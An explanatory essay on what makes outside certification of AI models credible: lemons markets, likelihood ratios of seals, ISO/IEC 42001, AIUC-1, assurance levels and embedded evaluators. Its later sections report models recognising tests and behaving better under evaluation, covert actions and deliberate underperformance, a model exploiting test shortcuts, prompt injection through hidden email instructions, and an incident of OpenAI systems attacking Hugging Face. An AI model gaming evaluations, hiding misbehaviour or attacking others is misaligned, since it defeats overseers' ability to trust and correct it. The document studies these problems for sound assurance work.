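# What makes third-party certification of AI models credible or hollow

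## What a certificate does and who certifies AI today

Certification is a statement by an outside body that something meets a stated standard. Rabbinical agencies certify food as kosher, Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods for fire safety, and factories worldwide hold certificates for how they manage quality. The certifier is the body that examines the product and issues the certificate. The seal is the mark or short statement that shows the certification to people who will never read the report behind it.

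Six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). People can learn a lot or almost nothing about a product from an auditor's signature.

### The buyer's problem

A credence quality is a property that a buyer cannot verify even after buying and using the product. For example, a family can eat a chicken without ever learning how the butcher killed it. Darby and Karni (1973) named products with such qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrasts them with clothes, which buyers can judge by sight, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it.

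Much of what people want to know about an AI model is hard to learn from using it. A hospital might use a model for a year and see no sign that it gives worse advice about one group of patients, or that it would help a stranger plan an attack if the request were phrased cleverly. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a review of early schemes, separates properties that outsiders can establish with enough data from those that require inside information. Bias is in the first group because it shows up as a trend over many observations, so an organised outsider can detect it even when a single customer cannot. How thoroughly a developer tested a model before release is in the second group, which the review calls "Potemkin attributes". A certifier who vouches for these needs access to the developer's records and staff.

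Hidden quality hurts honest sellers as well as buyers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why, using the example of used cars. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so if everyone could see the quality, every car could be sold at a gain to both sides.

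Now suppose only the owners know the quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars of quality 1 or less. Those cars average 0.5, and a buyer values an average one at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, the average falls to 0.375, and a buyer values that at about 0.56. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2 and buyers value it at 3p/4, which is less than p, so no car sells.

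The complete collapse depends on the numbers, and trade would survive if buyers valued the cars at more than twice what the owners did. A weaker conclusion applies more widely. Where buyers judge a whole group of sellers by its average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group, so the individual seller has little reason to supply it. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety and one that spends almost nothing can publish equally reassuring web pages.

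AI is a worse case than cars in one respect, because much of the harm people fear from advanced AI would fall on people other than the buyer, whereas Akerlof's buyers suffer from the lemons they buy. A customer who knew everything about a model's dangers might still not pay extra for a safer one. So the people who most need the certificate may be regulators, insurers and the general public.

Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, such as guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee compensates a buyer who notices a fault, and a brand name lets a disappointed buyer punish the seller. Both depend on the buyer eventually discovering the problem, which may never happen with a credence quality. A third party can solve this by checking the product on the buyer's behalf. Honest sellers also have a reason to invite this check because it distinguishes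 their truthful claims from a rival's false ones, as Lytton (2023) explains in *Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims*, a study of kosher certification. Certification can therefore arise even when no law requires it.

The certifier's own diligence, however, is a credence quality, because people who rely on a seal do not watch the inspection. Akerlof noted in 1970 that a certifying institution must itself be credible and that private institutions of this sort tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

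### Who does what

A full certification scheme has five parties. The standard owner writes and maintains the requirements. The developer builds the AI model and seeks the certificate. The certifier examines the model or the company, using its own auditors or another firm's, and decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditor supervises the certifiers. The fifth party is the reader of the seal, who might be a customer, an insurer or a government department.

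One organisation can hold several of these roles. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies maintain for this work, permits a scheme's owner to be a certifier too.

In debates about AI, people use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" almost interchangeably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* uses "third-party assessment" as a general term for assessment, evaluation, auditing or verification by outsiders. These activities commit people to quite different things.

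An evaluation measures something about a model. ISO/IEC's nearest term is "testing", which means determining a characteristic by a set procedure. An evaluator might find that a model complies with 2% of requests for help in building a weapon, but need not decide whether 2% is acceptable. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, states that a test can serve as the basis for a verdict but does not include one.

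An audit compares what the auditor finds with requirements written down beforehand. An outsider can review a company without such requirements, but that review is not an audit. In certification, an independent body also decides that the product or company has met the requirements and says so publicly. The certificate's scope is the systems, versions, risks and period it covers, and the certifier may have to repeat its checks to keep the certificate valid. ISO/IEC caution that the certifier's statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

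Certifiers can themselves be accredited. An accreditor, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada, attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent for a particular kind of work. Avani Desai was referring to this kind of oversight when asking "Who audits the AI auditors?" in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, a comment on the White House agreement. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if AI auditors had to be accredited.

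People in the trade also classify checks by who carries them out. A developer that tests its own model performs a first-party check. A customer that tests a model before buying it performs a second-party check, and ISO/IEC also counts regulators who act for consumers as second parties. A third-party check comes from someone independent of the developer with no stake as a user.

According to an ISO/IEC note, a check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the developer's behalf and under its control. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that the companies produce or on vendors that the companies select. Selecting the vendor does not by itself amount to control, but a developer that also defines the task and decides whether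 anyone sees the result comes very close to checking itself.

### How certification goes wrong

The simplest error is a false pass, a certificate for something that does not meet the standard. Cihon and colleagues distinguish this from a subtler problem, in which the product meets the standard but the standard doesn't cover what matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of an electrical safety rule for coffee pots that covers the cord but ignores the heating element. Every certificate under such a rule could be accurate, and a certified pot could still start a fire.

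False passes can come from simple incompetence. The ones that ruin schemes more often come from incentives, and three patterns recur across industries.

Certifier shopping means choosing whichever certifier or result gives the most favourable verdict. For example, a developer might commission draft assessments from three firms and publish only the most favourable one.

A certifier is captured when it serves the interests of those it examines. Cihon and colleagues worried that a planned Danish label for data security and responsible data use could create the conditions for capture, because a single organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits.

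Label dilution happens when a seal loses its meaning as standards fall, rival labels multiply or weak products obtain the seal. Akerlof gives the example of school diplomas. When employers cannot rely on a school's diplomas, its able students are harmed too.

The three patterns reinforce one another. If readers cannot tell a strict certifier from a lax one, developers have good reason to choose the lax one, and the strict certifier must relax its standards or lose clients. The same problem arises in the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. Adding more certifiers, which would help the customer in most markets, can therefore make a seal less reliable.

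### How far a seal should move its reader

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a seal indicates that a product is sound. It is the probability that a sound product carries the seal divided by the probability that an unsound one does.

Suppose a reader thinks 80 of 100 AI systems are sound. If 90% of the sound systems and 10% of the unsound ones pass certification, 72 sound systems and 2 unsound ones will carry the seal. The reader should then think a system with the seal is about 97% likely to be sound, since 72 of the 74 are. The calculation is faster with odds. The reader starts at 4 to 1 (80%), and multiplying by 9, the ratio of the two pass rates, gives 36 to 1.

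If 80 of 100 systems are sound and a certifier passes 90% of both the sound and the unsound ones, it certifies 72 sound systems and 18 unsound ones. 80% of the certified systems are sound, the same share as before certification, so the seal gives the reader no new information. The same would be true if the certifier failed 90% of applicants regardless of merit, so a low pass rate is poor evidence of a rigorous scheme.

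| Sound systems with the seal | Unsound systems with the seal | Likelihood ratio | Belief that a sealed system is sound (80% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 99% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 97% |
| 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 95% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 80% |

In the worked case, a certifier that stops rejecting sound systems altogether raises the ratio only from 9 to 10, while one that halves its false passes raises it to 18. A scheme with limited money should generally spend it on catching bad products, even if that annoys some good applicants.

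The row with 45% illustrates a limit to that advice. If the examination in a voluntary scheme is so burdensome that half the sound developers don't apply, a danger that Cihon and colleagues raise, the ratio falls by half even though the certifier is no worse at its job. In the worked case, where every system is examined, a system without a seal is only about 31% likely to be sound, but a reader can infer much less from a missing seal when some developers haven't applied.

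How much a reader should trust a certified system also depends on how much they trusted it before. Someone who gave a system a 20% chance of being sound should raise that to about 69% on seeing a seal with a likelihood ratio of 9. That is a large shift, but 69% is still far too low to trust the system with anything dangerous.

In practice, nobody can calculate the ratio without an independent way of learning which systems were sound. With electrical goods, fires show which products were unsound. With a rare and severe AI failure, the first clear evidence might be the event that the certificate was supposed to prevent.

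### What exists for AI in late 2026

When Cihon and colleagues surveyed AI certification in 2021, they found seven programmes and proposals, many of them little more than plans. Malta's government had launched a certificate for AI systems the summer before, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors, but had received no applications. Australia's chief scientist had proposed a "Turing Certification" in 2018, inspired partly by Fairtrade, but it had not been carried out. By contrast, Elements of AI, a Finnish civics course, had over 500,000 sign-ups, but it certified people who had completed most of the exercises and scored at least 50%.

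Cihon and colleagues were still hopeful, citing studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Those studies found that certified firms had more environmental practices, and that firms with those practices performed better. These findings are correlations, and firms that already run clean plants may be the most willing to apply.

Three years later, weak demand was still holding certification back. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by specialists from universities, companies and non-profits, described the field as almost ready but not yet operating, because certifiers will not invest in tools and training until they expect demand for certification. Legislators have since begun to create that demand. Illinois now requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to undergo independent audits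 every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

By late 2026 there are five main kinds of arrangement, and they look at quite different things.

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificates, chiefly under the standard ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for managing its AI | A certificate for the organisation |
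| Agent certificates, such as AIUC-1 | The safeguards around an AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user, and its behaviour in tests | A certificate for the agent product |
| Legally required bias audits, as in New York City | Whether a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and races at different rates | A published summary of the rates |
| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements; in many cases the developer does the checking | A declaration of conformity |
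| Outside evaluation and audit of frontier developers | A model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, or the company's internal controls | Usually a report, with no certificate |

Few of these certify that a model is safe. A company can hold a management-system certificate and still release a dangerous model, as long as it followed its procedures. The Certification Working Group complained that early standards of this type focus on how a company makes and carries out decisions, without specifying whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit. A bias audit covers one property of one kind of tool. The agent certificates come closer to certifying a product, but they cover an agent in a particular business setting, not the underlying model in all its uses. Frontier evaluators examine the models themselves but generally report findings without certifying the model.

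They have some reason to stop there. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and sees little agreement about which risks are important. Krywko observed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that the models also change faster than the methods for examining them. A certifier who wanted to declare a frontier model safe would first need agreement on what "safe" requires.

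In the meantime, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules. Under the White House accord, for example, the outside auditor is to assess whether each company's internal controls are working, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A developer with modest rules could pass such an audit more easily than one with demanding rules.

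## Deciding what the certificate claims

A bank that wants to buy a customer-service chatbot might receive a certificate from the seller. The certificate could mean that the seller has a committee that reviews AI risks, that engineers tested the chatbot before release, or that the chatbot kept customers' data private through a thousand attempts to trick it. The bank mostly wants to know whether the chatbot will keep that data private, so a certificate about the committee won't help it much, even if it's accurate.

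The standard owner has to choose whether to certify an organisation, a process or a product. Evidence about one supports only weak conclusions about the others, since a careful company can release a bad model and a careless one can release a good model by luck.

A certificate can report a pass or a level. A pass is simple, but it hides the difference between a narrow pass and an easy one, and it gives a developer who barely passes no reason to improve. Levels preserve more information, but readers can misunderstand what they measure. A level of assurance measures how thoroughly the auditor examined the product, unlike a hotel's stars, which rate the hotel itself. An auditor can therefore conclude with high assurance that a product is dangerous.

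A certificate also needs to specify the model's version and settings. A product name is too vague, because a developer may run several versions of a model under one name. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists settings that can change the risk while the model stays the same, including its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can use.

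The certificate needs an end date. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 normally run for three years with yearly surveillance visits. UL's standard for AI products, UL 3115, follows the same pattern, according to AI CERTs' *UL 3115*. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, involves a yearly audit and technical tests every three months. Three years is a reasonable term for certifying a company's procedures but very long for certifying a model.

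### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 as a standard for how organisations manage AI. Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard set out what a company must do. ISO (2025) sets separate requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it.

| Clause | What the auditor looks for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | A written boundary showing which AI activities the management system covers | The riskiest project may lie outside the boundary |
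| 5. Leadership | An AI policy from top management, with named responsibilities | Managers may override the policy when a launch date is close |
| 6. Planning | Assessments of risks and of effects on people, with a plan for dealing with them | The company sets its own risk criteria, which may be too generous |
| 7. Support | Competent staff, resources and controlled documents | The staff may be competent but too few to keep up |
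| 8. Operation | Records that the company carried out its plans and assessments | The model may have a dangerous ability that the company's own tests missed |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring, internal audits and management reviews | The company may be monitoring the wrong things |
| 10. Improvement | Corrections to the faults that the company finds | Nobody corrects a fault that nobody has noticed |

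An annex lists 38 controls on topics such as data origin and quality, the system life cycle, and suppliers. The company decides which controls apply and records why it left any out.

The auditor reads a sample of records and interviews staff, but does not normally run independent tests on the model. Suppose a company decides that its medical chatbot may give harmful advice in 2% of conversations, measures the rate every month and acts whenever it exceeds 2%. That company could do well on clauses 6, 8, 9 and 10. An auditor might object if the 2% limit contradicted the company's own policy or the law, but the standard sets no maximum rate of harmful advice.

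Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. The firm benefits when clients buy a second certificate, but its point follows from the standard's clauses.

A management-system certificate covers some things that a model test cannot, such as procedures that also apply to the company's next model and determine who has to act when something goes wrong. The certificate's value depends on whether people in the company follow those procedures.

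### Certificates without practice

Older management standards give some idea of how often practice falls short of the certificate, a gap researchers call "decoupling". *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and found that those that had implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had not.

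In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the ISO 14001 system was ceremonial. The case studies show that a company can keep a certificate while its employees treat the documents as something for the auditor, though nine cases are too few to establish how common this is.

Customers seem to influence which companies do this. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed Chinese firms certified to ISO 9000 quality standards, the family that includes ISO 9001. Firms followed the standard more closely when their customers monitored them and when they expected customers to punish lapses. The firms were reporting on themselves, so the true gap may be wider.

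These findings are compatible with the earlier studies in which ISO 14001 firms did better on average. Suppose that of 100 certified factories, 50 practise the standard and cut their pollution by 20%, and the other 50 change nothing. The average cut is 10%, so a researcher could correctly report that certification goes with cleaner production. But someone who lives next to one of these factories has only a 50% chance that it became cleaner.

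An AI certifier can narrow the gap by asking for evidence that is hard to prepare just for an audit visit. A developer can easily write a rule that a safety team must approve each release, but it is harder to produce dated approvals for ten past releases, especially if the auditor chooses the releases and checks the dates against the deployment logs.

### AIUC-1: certifying an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 controls in six domains, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

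The data and privacy domain concerns what an agent may collect and reveal. Tests can catch an agent that leaks a customer's address on request, but are less likely to catch a leak that happens only after a long and unusual conversation. The security domain includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Testers can try known tricks, but attackers may later invent new ones.

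According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the safety domain requires companies to have outsiders test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs such as high-risk advice, bias and deception. Companies must also have outsiders test for answers outside the agent's intended job, and set up alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person, though the alerts can only flag what their designers considered high-risk.

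The reliability domain covers mistakes that harm customers, such as invented facts. A general set of test questions may miss errors about one customer's unusual contract. The accountability domain covers who is responsible and what the company will do after a failure, so it shares a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001, which is that a company can write a good plan and ignore it. The society domain covers wider harms from misuse. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, which call for judgement. A buyer should therefore ask which controls were tested and which the auditor only read about.

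The process starts with deciding which agents to include and usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, explains that AIUC's team looks for gaps, helps the company fix them, and then tests the agent against attack scenarios before the evidence is audited. In the audit, firms such as BSI assess the company's governance, policies and operational controls.

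Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which one to certify, along with its tools, data and setting. KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain AIUC-1 certification for an AI capability. The certificate provides information only about that capability, not about any other AI that KPMG uses.

Even a long run of clean tests leaves room for failures. Suppose an agent passes 900 tests in a row, and the tests are a fair random sample of how people will use it. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.33% would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.9967^900 ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out failure rates above roughly 0.33% with 95% confidence. An agent below that rate that handles a million conversations a year could still fail nearly 3,300 times a year. Real tests are deliberately hostile, which makes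 a clean result more impressive but makes the failure rate in ordinary use difficult to calculate.

AIUC-1 can now be paired with SOC 2, an examination in which accountants report on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, maintains the SOC 2 criteria. In a Type 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, often several months. The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering in October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), and in November Schellman described a single examination that covers both cyber and AI risks.

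SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other because each covers risks the other misses. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email, and the company's AI agent could read it and forward confidential files. An ordinary SOC 2 examination could find nothing wrong, because every password and server control might have worked. AIUC-1 tests for this kind of attack but doesn't fully examine the company's ordinary security. Some companies combine the two with ISO/IEC 42001. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, added AIUC-1 to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

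Even all three together provide little information about the underlying model. If the model could help someone design a weapon, but the certified agent only handles invoices, the tests may never cover that ability. The criteria can also change while the name stays the same. The AICPA is revising those for SOC 2 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). A certificate or report should therefore give the edition of the standard as well as the version of the product.

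### Passing the test without having the property

AIUC-1's tests improve on reading policies because they measure behaviour. But behaviour in a test is only indirect evidence of behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, met emissions limits in the laboratory but far exceeded them on the road.

American regulators approved car models partly on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel software detected these tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, as the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015. Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars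 worldwide.

The laboratory measurements were accurate, but it was a mistake to infer from them how the cars would behave on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by using portable equipment to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of the cars exceeded the emissions limit by 5 to 35 times, although they had met it in the laboratory.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write their deception into the software. An AI model could learn a similar deception without anyone intending it. Developers train models with rewards, and a model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test can earn those rewards without behaving well elsewhere.

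To do this, a model must be able to recognise tests, and by 2025 models had become fairly good at it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The score is the probability of rating a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

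Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it sometimes does. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and when the researchers altered this reasoning, they found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the model recognised the tests.

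Anthropic reported a related experiment in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It suppressed patterns inside the model linked to recognising tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. Interventions like this can have side effects, so neither experiment gives a precise estimate of how models behave in real use.

A certificate can become much less informative if unsound systems recognise the examination. In the worked case from the previous section, 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones pass, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose half of the unsound systems recognise the examination and behave well until it ends, so they pass as often as sound ones. The pass rate for unsound systems then rises to 50%, and the ratio falls to 1.8. A reader who was 80% confident that a system was sound should be 88% confident after it passes, instead of 97%.

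Certifiers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. They can also keep their questions private so that a developer cannot train a model on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests. The model may still recognise that it is being tested, so a careful certificate would state that the model behaved well under test conditions and explain how the auditor checked whether it had recognised them.

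### How hard the auditor looked

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access lies in between.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could miss |
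|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, test logs, and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
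| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

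The paper's sample conclusions show how much the claims differ. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. An AAL-3 auditor might report that they saw every major training run.

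The two lower levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered, and they check that the model they examined is the one the public gets, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they mostly drop that assumption. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for an agreement between rival states.

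The levels that provide more confidence cost more. The paper roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, and the paper projected that AAL-2 would become achievable by the middle of the year.

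The levels are a proposal, and several contributors work for organisations that carry out or sell assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. The contributors nevertheless acknowledge that the lowest level, AAL-1, would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A company that advertised an "AAL-1 certificate" without explaining this would make a brief assessment sound thorough.

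### Why auditors need to look at the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company's risks. A developer might submit its well-behaved public chatbot while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. Or it might protect the chatbot well against misuse but carelessly store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had praised.

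A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help with a harmful project when someone splits the project into innocent-looking steps and gives the model tools to carry them out. Conversely, good controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

For these reasons the auditor would look at the models and systems, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a training run that the company did not mention. Interviews can reveal that staff routinely skip a check that exists on paper, the same problem Boiral found in factories.

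A company-wide audit is expensive, however, and its conclusion is less specific. The certificate needs to match its reader's decision. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, for example, may reasonably prefer strong evidence about that tool to moderate evidence about its maker.

Auditors of complete AI systems do not yet share a standard. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for documents about auditing how the parts of an AI system interact with each other, with users or with other systems. They started with 4,259 documents and kept 58. Fewer than 5% of the 58, or at most two documents, cited an established standard or certification.

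The 58 documents named 33 different qualities to assess, seven per document on average. One used "trust" to cover fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. Some claimed to audit a system but measured only the model inside it. Two certificates of "trustworthy AI" based on this literature could therefore cover almost entirely different things.

The 5% figure describes research more than commercial practice. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, before AIUC-1 existed, and excluded the ISO and IEEE standards themselves. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The figure doesn't show that 95% of AI audits ignore standards, but people writing new certification schemes will find little agreement in the research to draw on.

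### What survives an update

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that answers customers' questions about their bills. The agent runs on another company's model. In January the firm has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate for the agent and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. An outside evaluator has also published an AAL-1 report on the model. In February the model's developer replaces it with a new version. In March the firm allows the agent to issue refunds.

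| Claim in January | After the new model | After the refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| The firm follows its procedures for managing AI (ISO/IEC 42001) | Survives if the firm assessed the change properly | Survives on the same condition |
| The agent's safeguards passed their tests (AIUC-1) | True of the old agent only; needs a retest | Needs new tests, because the old ones didn't cover refunds |
| Security controls worked during the period examined (SOC 2 Type 2) | Still true of that period | Still true, but silent about the agent's new access to payments |
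| Testers found no serious ability to help with cyberattacks (AAL-1) | Lapses, because it concerned another model | Already lapsed; even for the old model, tools could have added abilities |

The ISO/IEC 42001 claim stays valid longest because it contains the least information about the product, while the claims customers care about most become invalid first.

Quarterly tests help less than they seem to. If the firm changes its agent every two weeks and the tests come every 13 weeks, the tested version is in use for only 2 weeks in 13, or about 15% of the time. Many of the changes will be trivial, but Brundage and colleagues point out that relaxing a filter slightly or switching on one new tool can materially change the risk. The AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer may not hear about the latest tests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the most recent quarterly results.

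Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and is withdrawn or downgraded when a material change means they no longer hold. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. Deciding which changes are material is difficult for AI. There is no agreed threshold, and a certificate that lapsed after every small correction would discourage firms from making corrections.

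The billing firm also may not know when the model underneath its agent changes. Davis and colleagues found that model providers and the firms that build on their models rarely worked together in audits to trace the whole chain. The certifier could require the firm to get advance notice of model changes from its supplier, or to run a fixed set of tests every day and report any shift in the results.

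In the meantime, precise wording solves part of the problem. The firm's certificate could state that version 2.1 of the billing agent revealed no customer's data to anyone else in 900 hostile tests in January. It could name the model the agent ran on and specify that the agent had permission to read accounts but not to change them. It could also state that the certificate lapses at the end of April, or sooner if the firm changes the model, adds a tool or loosens a filter.

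## Giving auditors access and the right to publish

A certifier can make a precise claim without having the evidence to support it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in the tests to achieve some of its successes, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator who saw only the scores would have reported more than twice the corrected figure.

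The same document describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo checked whether the model would do badly on purpose when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate thinking. In 52% of the samples, versus 0% of the comparison samples, these contained moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised an alignment test. Someone who saw only the answers would have been too confident in the result.

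When evaluators get access also matters. Until recently they often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then the company's staff may have used the model for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the most severe risks may arise during that period. Its main example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo traces the incident to a much earlier stage of development, which tests of a final version could not have covered. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more of this earlier testing, but the point about timing holds regardless.

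Evidence helps the public only if the evaluator can report it. If a developer can delete any finding it dislikes, the published reports will be favourable whether or not the model is sound. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence that the model is sound, however good the evaluator's access was.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to non-public models and records. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host them. Embedded evaluators produce reports, not certificates, but anyone certifying a frontier developer would need similar rights.

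A report that METR published in May 2026 was a more limited precedent. For it, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR made public.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Scale | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
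| Anthropic and METR | Internal tools and systems, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and results, monitoring records | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; special rules cover what employees say |
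| OpenAI and METR | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | METR works within agreed access and safety arrangements |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
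| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | A group of embedded researchers | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

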